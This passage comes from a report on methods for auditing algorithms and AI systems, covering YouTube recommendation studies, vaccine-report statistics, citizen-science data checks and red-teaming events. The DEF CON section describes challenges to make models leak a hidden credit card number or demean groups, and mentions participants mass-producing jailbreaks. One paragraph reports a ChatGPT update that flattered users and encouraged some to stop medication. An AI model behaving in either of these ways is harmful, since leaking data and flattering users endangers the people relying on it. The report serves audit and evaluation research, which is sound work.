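| Recommendations | People could ignore them | Accounts always followed them, for 20 steps |
| Channels of concern | 322 "alternative" and 290 extremist channels, mostly right-wing | 4,150 "problematic" channels, including some socialist and religious conservative ones |
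| Main result | 3% of people went down a rabbit hole | 36% of accounts met at least one recommendation to such a channel |

Much of the gap between 3% and 36% comes from what the researchers counted. Haroon and colleagues found that problematic channels made up only 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth. But if 2% of recommendations are for such channels, an account that follows 20 recommendations has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of encountering at least one.

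Chen and colleagues used a much stricter test. In their sample, 7.3% of people followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel. The share fell to 5.4% when they counted only moves to a more extreme type of channel, to 4.7% when they also left out people who already subscribed to the recommended channel, and to 3.0% when they left out subscribers to any channel of that type.

The main remaining difference is in behaviour. The automated accounts watched only political videos during training and then followed every recommendation. Real people mostly watched other things, and mainstream news channels accounted for only 3.6% of their videos. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that their audit shows what would happen if users followed the recommendations, whereas Chen and colleagues measured how often people did follow them. YouTube's system could easily have recommended videos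 that led to extremist content, even if few people followed those recommendations.

Unlike automated accounts, the panel also showed how people reached alternative and extremist videos and who watched them. About half of the visits came from outside YouTube, for example through links on other sites. Because many participants had answered a political survey in 2018, the researchers could show that people with hostile attitudes to women spent more time on these videos.

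However, the researchers had trouble recruiting the group that mattered most to the study, people with high levels of racial or gender resentment. They wanted extra participants from this group because they expected them to watch more extremist videos. The survey company interviewed 1,000 of them, but only 97 installed the extension, compared with 778 of the 2,000 people in the national sample. Some of the others may have used a browser that the extension didn't support. Weighting can correct for inviting too many resentful people, but it can't show whether those who installed the extension had the same viewing habits as those who didn't. If people who watched extremist videos were more likely to refuse, the study underestimated extremist viewing.

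After weighting, 0.6% of participants, equivalent to about seven people, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. The finding that most people watched no videos from these channels is therefore much more reliable than any estimate of the total time spent on them.

Newer panel research has found the same kind of concentration elsewhere. *Data Donation*, from the American research organisation NORC, describes an analysis of donated TikTok, Facebook and Instagram data in which 10% of users saw about half of all the gambling content. An audit with 20 randomly chosen participants would have a 12% chance of including none of those users. NORC also found that Black, Latino, lower-income and rural participants saw a disproportionate number of food and drink advertisements, a pattern that a handful of volunteers could not have established.

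### Realistic use and experimental control

The YouTube studies fit a common view that auditors have to trade realism for control. At Dai's workshop, the researcher Serina Chang argued that this trade-off is direct. Records of ordinary use show what people do, but not what would have happened if the system had treated them differently. Researchers can change one thing at a time with sock puppets, but they have to invent the users these accounts simulate.

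Auditors do face a trade-off between realism and control, but it isn't strict. Chen's team lost some realism without gaining control, because it recorded only what people did in a desktop browser, missing videos they watched in the phone app, and because participants knew that researchers were watching. Haroon's accounts could have been more realistic if they had copied real people's viewing histories and ignored most recommendations, as real people do, and the researchers could still have varied one factor at a time.

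Whether an audit can use invented participants depends partly on whose behaviour has to be realistic. Bertrand and Mullainathan invented their job applicants, but the employers were real and did not know about the study. This gave the researchers full control over the applicants' names and a realistic measure of the employers' decisions.

Researchers can also run experiments on real users. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) reports that recommendations designed to keep people within one point of view had little short-term effect on political polarisation. Such experiments still depend on who agrees to take part, and they can't rule out effects that build up over years. But when researchers assign participants to different recommendations at random, the volunteers' unusual traits are spread evenly across the groups, apart from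 chance. Selection bias then limits how widely the result applies, but it doesn't create a false difference between the groups.

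## Drawing conclusions from volunteer reports

The number of reports an open call attracts is easy to misread. Suppose two chatbots each attract 100 reports of harmful answers. The first is used 100,000 times and gives a harmful answer in 1% of uses, and one in ten of the people affected sends a report. The second is used 10,000 times and gives a harmful answer in 2% of uses, and half of the people affected send a report. The second chatbot fails at twice the rate of the first, even though both attract the same number of reports.

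The number of reports equals the number of uses times the failure rate times the number of reports per failure. The organisers know only the number of reports, so they can't work out the failure rate.

The same is true of the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which accepts reports from anyone. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which helps run it, notes in *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* that COVID-19 was a partial exception, because vaccinators reported the doses they gave. Even then, the CDC didn't know how many people had a side effect and didn't report it.

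### From a share of reports to a relative risk

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a way to learn something from reports without knowing how many harms go unreported. They compare a group's share of the reports with its share of the reference population. The method uses four quantities:

- relative risk: the group's rate of harm divided by the rate for everyone
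- reports per harm: the number of reports people send, including mistaken ones, divided by the number of harms they suffer
- β: the ratio between the group's share of reports and its share of the population that the test has to establish
- b: the most that the group's reports per harm could be, as a multiple of the average

The derivation takes four steps:

1. Dividing the group's share of reports by its share of the population gives the same number as dividing its reports per person by everyone's reports per person.
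2. Reports per person equal harms per person times reports per harm. This is true of the group and of everyone.
3. The ratio of shares therefore equals the relative risk times the group's reports per harm, divided by the average reports per harm.
4. If the ratio of shares is at least β, and the group's reports per harm are at most b times the average, the relative risk is at least β / b.

If a group makes up 20% of a system's users and the test establishes that it sends at least 35% of the reports, then β is 0.35 / 0.20 = 1.75. If the group sends at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm as average, its relative risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4, so its members suffer harm at least 40% more often than average. If it could send up to twice as many reports per harm, the bound falls to 1.75 / 2 = 0.875. The group could then be suffering less harm than average but reporting more of it, so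 the reports would not establish a disparity in harm.

Even a reporting rate of one in 1,000 harmed people doesn't matter, as long as the group isn't much readier to report than everyone else. But auditors can't estimate b from the reports alone, because the reports leave out people who were harmed and said nothing. They have to assume a value or get one from another source, such as a survey. They should at least publish the break-even point. Here, the group suffers more harm than average unless it sends at least 75% more reports per harm than average.

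### Testing as the reports arrive

If 35 of the first 100 reports come from the group, its long-run share of reports could still be 26%, because the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way.

Organisers also tend to check the figures repeatedly, which raises the chance of a false alarm. If they run a test at the 5% level once, that chance is 5%. If they run it at ten evenly spaced points as the data come in, and stop at the first positive result, it is about 19%. With enough checks, a false alarm becomes almost certain.

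Dai and colleagues use tests that allow for this, one of which works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with £1 and bets on each report coming from the group, at odds that would be fair if the group's true share were 35%. If the share is 35% or less, she can't expect to make a profit, and her chance of reaching £10 is at most 10%, however long she plays. The auditors can therefore check her total after every report and raise an alarm when it reaches £10, with at most a 10% risk of a false alarm.

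Suppose half of the reports actually come from the group. With the best fixed stake, her money is multiplied by about 1.43 when a report comes from the group and by 0.77 when it doesn't, so she reaches £10 after roughly 49 reports. In practice she doesn't know the best stake, so the method adjusts it as she goes and usually needs more reports.

Testing many groups also increases the risk of a false alarm. With 29 independent tests, each with a 10% risk, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 95%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk by the number of groups. The gambler now needs £290 instead of £10. This takes about 120 reports, only two and a half times as many as she needs to reach £10, because her winnings multiply.

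Small groups are at a greater disadvantage. A group that makes up 2% of users and sends 5% of the reports is as over-represented as one that makes up 20% of users and sends 50%. But for the smaller group, the gambler would need about 780 reports to reach £10, even without the correction. An open call could easily close before collecting enough evidence about a small minority.

### Heart inflammation after vaccination

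Dai and colleagues tried the method on real reports about the COVID-19 vaccines, which raise the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in young men. They went through the VAERS reports that mentioned myocarditis in the order they arrived and tested 29 groups defined by age, sex or both.

In every version of the test, men aged 18 to 29 were the first group to trigger an alarm. This took between 34 and 111 reports, depending on the type of test and whether β was 2, 2.5 or 3. The alarms would have come between 22 February and 20 April 2021. Boys aged 12 to 17 followed after 241 to 612 reports, in May or early June. Regulators had not authorised vaccination for 12- to 15-year-olds until May.

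The result for young men holds up well to differences in reporting. They passed the test even at β = 3, so if they sent twice as many reports per case as average, their relative risk would still be at least 1.5.

Reports of myocarditis in young men after vaccination don't show that the vaccine caused it. Young men might get myocarditis more often than other people even without being vaccinated. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Adverse Events Reporting System*, analysts need to know the normal rate of an illness to judge whether it is higher after vaccination, and the public VAERS database doesn't contain that information. Later studies supplied stronger evidence about the cause.

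The researchers also knew from hindsight which illness to look for, though they suggest that the case studies doctors published in early 2021 could have prompted such a test at the time. The order of the reports may also partly explain the speed of detection. The most cautious test needed 69 reports to raise an alarm at β = 2, but when the researchers shuffled the reports 100 times, it raised one within the first 100 reports in only about 20 of the runs.

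VAERS also differs from an open call. Vaccine manufacturers and health professionals have to report certain events. Myocarditis is a medical diagnosis, but someone who thinks an algorithm treated them unfairly usually has no professional to confirm it. The government had figures on who had been vaccinated, although the researchers had to estimate the share of young men by multiplying the share of young people by the share of men.

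### Simulated complaints about mortgages

The second test used US mortgage applications from 2019, in which The Markup had found racial disparities. Dai and colleagues selected applications for conventional loans at three of the largest lenders and divided the applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio.

No reports existed, so the researchers simulated them in three ways. The table shows results for the betting-based test, averaged over 100 random orders. "True risk" is the actual relative risk, calculated from the full records, of the first group to trigger an alarm.

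| Who reports a refusal | Highest b in any group | β = 1.2: reports needed | β = 1.2: true risk | β = 1.8: reports needed | β = 1.8: true risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 1.4 | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone | 2.3 | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly people with poor finances | 2.7 | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The largest figure leaves out one run that had still not raised an alarm after 40,000 reports.

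The second row shows why it is risky to assume a low b. Everyone who is refused a loan sends a report, so no group is readier to complain than another. Yet b reaches 2.3 because some groups include more people with heavy debts whom the lenders refused. Their reports count towards the total but don't involve the harm in question.

With β = 1.2 and b = 2.3, the formula guarantees a relative risk of only 0.52, which is useless. The first group to trigger an alarm actually had a relative risk of 1.65 on average, but auditors with only the reports could not have known this. A faster test did badly when β was 1.6 and the reports came mostly from people with poor finances. It raised an alarm after 271 reports on average, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

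These simulations resemble an open call less than the vaccine test does. An applicant's chance of reporting depended only on their finances, not on trust in the organisers, command of English or fear of retaliation. If one racial group trusted the organisers more than others did, b could rise in a way the researchers didn't test.

Their measure of harm also needs care because it can differ between groups even when a lender treats applicants with healthy finances equally. It divides the refusals of these applicants by all applicants in the group. Suppose a lender refuses 10% of applicants with healthy finances in every group, but these applicants make up 60% of one group and 30% of another. The rate of harm is then 6% in the first group and 3% in the second.

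### Campaigns, publicity and unknown populations

Coordinated reporting can produce a convincing disparity from very few reports. Suppose a group is 20% of users, suffers harm at the average rate and sends 20 of the first 100 reports. If an organisation then persuades 25 more members of the group to report, the group has sent 45 of 125 reports, or 36%. That is 1.8 times its share of users, and the whole excess comes from the campaign.

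The 25 new reports may all be true, but a union that encourages its members to report real problems raises their reports per harm just as effectively as invented complaints would. This is a problem for community-led audits, which often rely on an organisation to find people. One solution is to ask people who submit reports how they heard about the audit and analyse each route separately. For reports that came through a union, the reference population would be the union's members, so auditors would compare, say, women's share of those reports with their share of the membership.

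Publicity can have a similar effect. *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome*, which covers 21 years of VAERS reports about a nerve disorder, lists extra reporting during periods of high public attention as one weakness of the data. Publicity distorts a comparison of shares less than it distorts a count. If a news story doubles reporting in every group, the shares stay the same. But if the story is about young men, they and their doctors may start reporting cases they would otherwise have ignored, which would raise their share. An alarm that comes before the publicity is therefore stronger evidence than one that comes after it.

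The method also requires auditors to know the group's share of the reference population, and an error in that share is as damaging as an error in b. In the example with 35% of reports, if the group is 28% of users instead of 20%, the ratio falls from 1.75 to 1.25, and with b = 1.25 the guaranteed relative risk falls from 1.4 to 1.

Dai and colleagues think standard estimation techniques can handle this problem, and say the tests can be adapted if the population changes over time. That is reasonable for vaccines and mortgages, where governments collect the figures. For a chatbot or a hiring tool, often only the company knows who uses it or applies through it. Dai describes the AI Observatory, a new project that gathers real chatbot conversations from around the internet, but notes that reconstructing a company's private data from outside is fundamentally difficult. Auditors who have to guess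 should try a range of shares. They could also ask the company for totals by group, a much smaller request than asking for individual records.

### Deciding in advance what will lead to action

Even a sound result can sit unused in a database. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose reporting systems that tie evidence to action from the start. People report their experiences of one particular AI system, an administrator continually combines the reports to look for patterns, and certain patterns lead to action. The administrator could be the company that makes the system, an organisation that uses it, or an outsider. The paper gives these examples:

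| System | Administrator | Pattern that leads to action | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines (VAERS, already in use) | US health agencies | Unusually frequent reports of a side effect | Further research and a public warning |
| A bank's lending algorithm (hypothetical) | A non-profit | One group suffers disproportionate harm | Gathering evidence for a discrimination case |
| An AI tool that writes notes of medical appointments (studied at a hospital) | The hospital | Errors that could affect patients' safety | Guidance for staff and feedback to the developer |
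| ChatGPT (speculative) | OpenAI | Dangerous behaviour on a large scale | A return to the previous version |

Many existing systems handle each report separately, unlike VAERS, where officials continually look for patterns. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to the companies concerned, which have to respond. Academics have found worrying trends by analysing the complaints together, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted, though such influence might be hard to see from outside.

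Social media can also expose faults informally. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and it even encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. Complaints spread on Twitter, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues point out that this problem was unusually likely to go viral because it affected all kinds of users and produced funny or shocking screenshots. A fault that affects only a small group may never attract such attention.

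Setting the threshold for action in advance stops an administrator from dismissing an inconvenient result by raising the standard of proof. It also lets people organizing a campaign know what threshold they must reach. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that people might game the system, or that hardly anyone might report. They leave both risks to be tested in practice, because they know of no public reporting system of this kind for AI in mainstream use.

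### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) uses people's unprompted posts as a substitute for a reporting system. The dataset contains 137,154 posts by 89,346 users of the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, written between December 2022 and November 2025. Software grouped the posts into recurring topics, and a language model labelled each post.

Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both shares started to climb around 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o.

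The researchers then replayed the posts in date order and tested for growth after each day, with the same kind of error control as in the vaccine study. The first alarm for therapy came on 29 October 2024. This method needs no reference population because it compares a topic with its own past, but it depends on reporting behaviour. If people became less embarrassed about discussing therapy with a chatbot, the share of posts about it would rise even if use stayed the same.

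Dai and colleagues argue that the alarm would have come months before OpenAI or the public seemed aware of the psychological effects, but this lead is less clear than they suggest. OpenAI had raised the possibility of emotional reliance in its GPT-4o safety report in August 2024, and The Washington Post ran an article on AI therapy four days before the date of the alarm. The posts added a measure of how quickly this kind of use was growing, which neither publication had provided.

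The alarm also benefited from hindsight, as the vaccine test did. The researchers already knew that therapy had become important when they chose to monitor it. The successful test used a set of topics from April 2024, while the set the software learned from the first 16 weeks of posts never produced an alarm about therapy. The test also used a low threshold, a relative rise of more than 5%.

The researchers don't claim that GPT-4o caused the change, because OpenAI introduced other features at around the same time, including a memory that carries information between conversations. The posts also can't show how many people use ChatGPT for emotional support, because Reddit's users tend to be young, male, white and educated, and people post what seems new or stirs strong feelings. Fewer posts about programming, for instance, may mean that using ChatGPT to write code had become too ordinary to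 mention.

A surge in one topic can also lower the share of another. If 10 of 100 daily posts are about therapy and 100 complaints about a new model are added, therapy's share falls from 10% to 5%, even though the number of posts about it hasn't changed. The researchers therefore checked the total number of posts, and found that changes in that total didn't match the trends they reported.

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, the forum received 4,898 posts in about a week, including 1,332 complaints about the change. At least 406 of those complaints (30%) involved therapy, companionship or a sense of emotional loss. OpenAI's own study had found that only 1.9% of messages involved companionship and social or emotional issues. Dai and colleagues take the gap as some evidence of how much this use mattered to people. That seems fair, but the 30% is a share of complaints from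 people upset enough to post, so we can't use it to correct the 1.9% estimate for messages.

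## Checking the quality of the data

Some reports are wrong. A volunteer may misremember a chatbot's answer or send the same complaint twice, and the audit's software can also introduce errors. Auditors can measure many of these errors and remove some, which is much easier if they plan the checks before the data arrive.

Much of the evidence about which checks work comes from citizen science, in which volunteers collect or sort data for researchers. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a 2025 review, lists 46 studies in which volunteers' data were at least as good as professionals', 24 with neutral or mixed results and eight in which the volunteers' data were worse. Projects that publish such comparisons probably take more care than most, so the figures are better evidence that volunteers can produce good data than that they usually do.

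Most projects rely on experts to check what volunteers send. *The role of citizen science in mosquito-borne disease surveillance and control* (2026) reports that experts led the checking in 33 of 61 studies and only three used fully automated classification. Expert review becomes expensive once thousands of reports come in, so it helps to prevent errors earlier.

### Defining what counts and training people

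*A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2016) examines Snapshot Serengeti, a project in which more than 28,000 volunteers identified and counted animals in photographs from a Tanzanian national park. When a photograph showed a few animals close up and more in the distance, volunteers' counts tended to form two clusters, presumably because some people counted only the animals in front. Even experts gave the same count only 74% of the time, so a clearer rule about which animals to count would probably have helped more than greater care from volunteers.

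An audit needs similar rules for identifying and counting failures. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine and corrects itself when the user objects, the organisers have to decide whether that is a failure. If it repeats the dose three times in one conversation, they have to decide whether to count one failure or three. Testing the rules on a few dozen real cases will expose most of the gaps, because people will disagree about cases where the rules are unclear.

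Training also helps, often quickly. In *COVERater*, half an hour with a training app cut people's average error in estimating how much ground a plant covers from 7.6% to 5.2%. In *Marine Citizen Science and the Conservation of Mediterranean Corals*, volunteers with two days' training estimated damage to coral more consistently than those with one day's, and came close to the scientists.

However, training can make people less likely to notice anything unexpected. *The training–discovery paradox* (Ogunseye, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) examined 206 discoveries by volunteers. Among people who had learned explicit rules for what to look for, 87% of the discoveries were of the kind the project wanted, compared with 44% among untrained people. The two groups mostly used different websites, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They taught some students the defining features of an invented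 insect, showed others examples without rules, and told a third group nothing. All the students then described the same 20 pictures.

The students who had learned the rules said less than half as much about background objects, such as a bird in the sky, as the untrained students did. A repeat of the test with 84 other students gave a similar result. The test used drawings of insects, which are very different from a system that affects someone's job, and people with a personal stake may notice more. Still, it seems sensible to train volunteers to record problems without telling them which problems to expect. The organisers can then train a separate group to classify the reports.

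### Recording the context automatically

Software can record the full input and output, the time, and the system's version and settings more reliably than volunteers can. It can also record attempts nobody would think to report. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a public test of the language model OLMo in which the platform logged every prompt and answer. Without such a log, if a participant tried 500 prompts and submitted only the five that failed, the failure rate could look like 100% instead of 1%.

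The log is also useful for checking people's arguments. McGregor and colleagues found that the data behind several reports did not support what the participants had written.

### Having several people judge the same item

Snapshot Serengeti showed each photograph to an average of about 27 volunteers and accepted the most popular answer. Swanson and colleagues compared the results with 3,829 photographs that experts had checked. The volunteers' combined answer was right 97.9% of the time, compared with 96.6% for individual experts. A single volunteer was right about 85% of the time, five together about 90% and ten about 95%.

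When volunteers largely agreed, their combined answer was almost always right, but when their answers varied widely, it was right only 85% of the time, so experts could concentrate on the disputed photographs.

The method was much less accurate for rare animals. Volunteers' combined answers were right for only 70% of the photographs they labelled as jackals and 50% of those they labelled as aardwolves. For some very rare species, even using 30 volunteers did not help much. This is a concern for audits, which often look for rare failures.

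Auditors who ask two reviewers to classify the same reports, for example by flagging those that describe discrimination, should measure how often the two reviewers agree. The simple percentage of agreement can be misleading.

| | Reviewer B flags it | Reviewer B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A flags it | 4 | 6 |
| Reviewer A does not | 6 | 84 |

The two raters agree on 88 reports, but 84 of those are reports that neither flagged. Each rater flagged 10 reports, and only four of these were the same.

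Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. If each reviewer flagged 10% of reports at random, both would flag 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of them and neither would flag 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so they would agree on 82%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each reviewer had flagged half of the reports and they had still agreed on 88, kappa would have been 0.76, so auditors should publish the full table as well as kappa. Ogunseye and colleagues reported a very high kappa of 0.987 for two people who sorted the 206 discoveries into types.

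Kappa measures whether reviewers agree, not whether they are right, so two people who share a misunderstanding will agree perfectly. People can also reasonably disagree about whether an answer is insulting, in a way they can't about whether a photograph shows a jackal. If one reviewer in five belongs to the group that the answer is about, a majority vote may overrule the person who understood it best. Auditors should therefore check who disagrees before they treat the minority as mistaken.

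### Adding items with known answers

Even accurate reviewers can greatly overestimate the failure rate when failures are rare. Suppose they read 10,000 chatbot answers, of which 100 are harmful, and judge 98% of both harmful and harmless answers correctly. They would flag 98 of the harmful answers, but also 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The audit would report a rate of 2.96%, nearly three times the true rate of 1%.

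To find out how often reviewers make mistakes, auditors can mix in items whose answers they already know. They can then correct the estimate:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.0296 − 0.02) / (0.98 − 0.02) = 0.01, which is the true rate. But if the false alarm rate had been wrongly estimated from the known items as 3%, the formula would give a rate slightly below zero. When failures are this rare, it is safer to have someone recheck all 296 flagged answers and a random sample of the rest.

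The known items should test every question that reviewers have to answer. In *Data Reliability in a Citizen Science Protocol for Monitoring Stingless Bees*, volunteers and experts who watched the same videos gave similar counts of bees entering and leaving the nest, but volunteers who watched other people's videos reported pollen on the bees more often than the experts did. Experienced people need testing too. *Identifying, reducing, and communicating uncertainty in community science* cites one study in which observers with more expertise made more false reports of rare species, though another found no such pattern.

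### Duplicates, extreme contributors and exclusions

Auditors should delete the copy when one person sends the same report twice. If two people independently report the same output, auditors should keep both reports but link them, so that they can count the problem once and still count both people affected.

A few people may also send a large share of the reports. They could be pranksters or the project's most diligent volunteers, so the number of reports alone is a poor reason to exclude them. Auditors can check a sample of these people's reports, limit how many count per person, or calculate the results with and without them. They should publish the method they chose, how many reports it removed and how the results changed.

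### Mozilla's study of regretted videos

Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) shows how much such choices can matter. Volunteers used Mozilla's browser extension, RegretsReporter, to report videos they regretted watching on YouTube. The extension recorded each reported video and how the volunteer had reached it, such as through a search or a recommendation. Volunteers could also send a trail of up to five pages they had visited beforehand. The extension counted the videos each volunteer watched but did not keep a list of them.

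| Stage, July 2020 to May 2021 | Number |
|---|---|
| Installations | 37,380 |
| People who sent a report | 1,662 (4.4% of installations) |
| Reports | 3,362 |
| Reports that research assistants reviewed | 1,141 (34% of reports) |
| Videos judged unfit for YouTube or for recommendation | About 139 (12.2% of those reviewed) |

Mozilla opens its web page about the study by saying that Mozilla and 37,380 YouTube users conducted the research. Most of those users contributed only a count of the videos they watched.

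Mozilla deliberately left "regret" undefined so that people could report any kind of bad experience. This brought in problems that YouTube's rules don't cover, such as unwanted videos that kept appearing, but it also means that the reports don't all measure the same thing. Mozilla then had 41 research assistants at the University of Exeter judge videos against those rules, using questions that a group of experts had developed over three months. The assistants thought that about one video in eight should not be on YouTube or should not be recommended, but Mozilla acknowledges that they were not experts in misinformation or illegal content.

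Mozilla gives a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 14.2% for this figure. The interval accounts for chance variation in which reports the assistants reviewed, but not for the assistants' mistakes. Mozilla does not say whether it picked the reports at random, and it gives no kappa or other measure of agreement between the assistants.

The best-known finding was that 71% of the reports were about recommended videos. But Mozilla also cites YouTube's statement that recommendations account for 70% of viewing time, so 71% is roughly what we would expect if recommended videos were no worse than others. The reporting rates are better evidence that they were worse. Volunteers reported 13.9 of every 10,000 recommended videos they watched and 9.6 of every 10,000 they found by searching. Mozilla calls this 40% higher, although the published rates give 45%. Some of the gap could arise because a person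 who searches for a conspiracy video and gets one may not regret watching it.

Mozilla notes that its rates are no higher than YouTube's estimate that about 17 in 10,000 views are of videos that break the rules, and takes this as some support for its concept of regret. The comparison is weak because, if the assistants' 12.2% applies to recommended videos, they would have judged only about 1.7 of the 13.9 per 10,000 unfit.

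The rates also depend on which viewing is counted. Mozilla stopped counting a volunteer's viewing once 56 days had passed since their last report, or since installation if they had never sent one. If they later sent a report, it counted all their viewing again. The rule is reasonable because people who have forgotten about the extension may regret videos without reporting them, but it raises the rate. Suppose volunteers watch the same number of videos every day for 224 days and send reports only on the day they install the extension. Mozilla would count a quarter of their viewing, so the rate would be four times as high as it would be otherwise.

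This affects the absolute rates more than the comparison between recommendations and searches, because that comparison mostly involves the same people. But it could affect comparisons between countries. Mozilla found 17.5 reports per 10,000 videos in countries where English is not the main language and 11.0 where it is. If volunteers in some countries stopped reporting sooner, the rule would remove more of their viewing. Mozilla mentions cultural differences in reporting as another possible explanation.

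Finally, Mozilla excluded two people who had filed 231 and 109 reports. The next most active person had filed 65. Mozilla does not make clear whether its total of 3,362 reports includes these 340. They were 10% of all reports if it does and 9% if it does not. Their effect on the number of reports from a single country could be much larger. In a country with 100 other reports, adding the 231 would more than triple the number. Mozilla deserves credit for publishing the exclusions and its reasons, but readers also need the results with those two people included.

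### Grading chatbot failures at DEF CON

At the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas in August 2023, 2,244 people tried to make eight language models give outputs they shouldn't. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, make an arithmetic error or produce a claim that one group of people is less valuable than others. According to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, contestants had 50 minutes, and seven judges scored their submissions.

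In most of the misinformation challenges, an error counted only if judges could check the facts on Wikipedia. This definition helped judges decide quickly, but it excluded errors about people and places that Wikipedia barely covers.

Participants submitted 6,384 conversations. If only one judge graded each conversation, each judge would have had about 900 to grade. The judges accepted 2,702 conversations, or 42%. The rate in the slides is 45.39%, which would be consistent with about 430 submissions being left ungraded and excluded from the total.

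Participants submitted only the conversations in which they thought they had succeeded, so neither percentage is a failure rate for the models. The accepted submissions were about 15% of all 17,469 conversations, but participants were trying to cause failures in those conversations. Chouldechova and colleagues (2024), in *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, argue that success rates from such tests generally should not be compared across times, settings or systems. The organisers explained that some models at the event had little safety training while others came with extra layers of protection, and that the data did not identify which company's model had produced each answer (reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*, 2024).

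At the 2024 event, which McGregor and colleagues helped to run, 495 participants tested a single system, OLMo, and had to provide stronger evidence. They had to show that OLMo violated its model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how it should behave, and explain how they had chosen their data. AI Village's *Rubric* told judges to consider whether the report described a violation, whether published tests already covered the behaviour, and whether the evidence was sound.

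The judges received 200 reports and fully reviewed only those that passed quick initial checks. Most failed these checks, usually because they contained an example of a known weakness rather than evidence of a pattern. To keep people motivated, the judges began paying $50 for an interesting single failure and $500 for a systematic one. Participants then discovered that they could mass-produce jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's restrictions, and the judges stopped paying $50 for those at the end of the first day.

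These changes improved the later reports, but they also mean the number accepted each day depends on the rules as well as the model. One participant was frustrated early on at having single examples rejected, but later won two $500 prizes and $1,000 for the best body of work.

Another new rule required submissions in English, because the judges had trouble grading languages such as Japanese and Korean, according to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*. The rule made grading more reliable, but it also excluded failures that speakers of other languages might have found. In a challenge in Asia later that year, more than 350 people in nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in both English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025).

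For a third DEF CON event, the organisers decided to pay people to find mistakes in the tests themselves. AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3* explains that the 2023 event did not uncover unknown flaws, and that the 2024 event revealed faulty tests that could give false assurance about a model.

### When researchers' software makes the mistakes

Professional teams also make mistakes in setting up an audit. While processing reports from the 2024 event, the organisers found that they had configured OLMo's safety filter more permissively than expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to refuse rather than blocking the answer itself. Some of the failures participants found were therefore due to the event's configuration.

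A volunteer's mistake usually affects one report, while an error in a researcher's software can affect thousands of records in the same way. *Invisible to the Machine* (Pitenin, 2026) gives a rare full account of such an error. Pitenin's team listed 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars in two areas of Bali, then asked four AI assistants for recommendations and collected 2,208 answers. They wanted to know which venues the assistants recommended and why. One theory was that the assistants were more likely to recommend venues listed in an open dataset from Foursquare, a company that collects information about places.

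The team's early analysis supported the theory. The odds of being recommended (the chance that a venue is recommended divided by the chance that it isn't) were 1.70 times as high for venues with a Foursquare listing as for venues without one. This figure is called an odds ratio, and a ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups.

This result depended on software that matched the names in the assistants' answers to the venues on the list. The software missed some matches because assistants use nicknames, old names and different spellings. It missed them more often for venues that were not on Foursquare, which made those venues look as if no assistant had recommended them.

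Software that misses more recommended venues in one group than in another can create an apparent effect where there is none. Suppose 100 venues are on Foursquare and 100 are not, and assistants recommend 20 from each group. The true odds ratio is 1. If the software recognises all 20 of the recommended venues on Foursquare but only 13 of the other 20, the odds are 20/80 and 13/87, and the measured odds ratio is about 1.7.

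After the team repaired the matching, the odds ratio fell to 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.13), even though the assistants' answers had not changed. This is a null result because the interval includes 1.

Another error made venues with listed opening hours seem much less likely to be recommended, with an odds ratio of 0.54. The team had added 70 venues to the list after checking names that the assistants mentioned, but its request for information about those venues left out opening hours. As a result, a group of venues that had nearly all been recommended appeared to have no hours. The false effect was still statistically significant after a correction for testing several factors.

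Pitenin says that checks planned in advance caught both errors, but elsewhere says that the team identified the opening-hours problem afterwards. The checks were more thorough than in most audits. A second AI model independently labelled 95 answers, a person settled the disagreements, and the team audited 100 matches by hand. Norly, the company that funded and carried out the study, sells tools that help hospitality businesses manage reviews and become more visible to AI systems. It therefore had a commercial interest in the subject, though it had not set out to find the Foursquare result.

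Local people could have helped with the matching. Café owners in Bali would probably recognise many of the nicknames and old names that the software failed to match. The team could have shown them a list of unmatched names without giving up control of the sample or the analysis.

### How sock puppets can misrepresent real use

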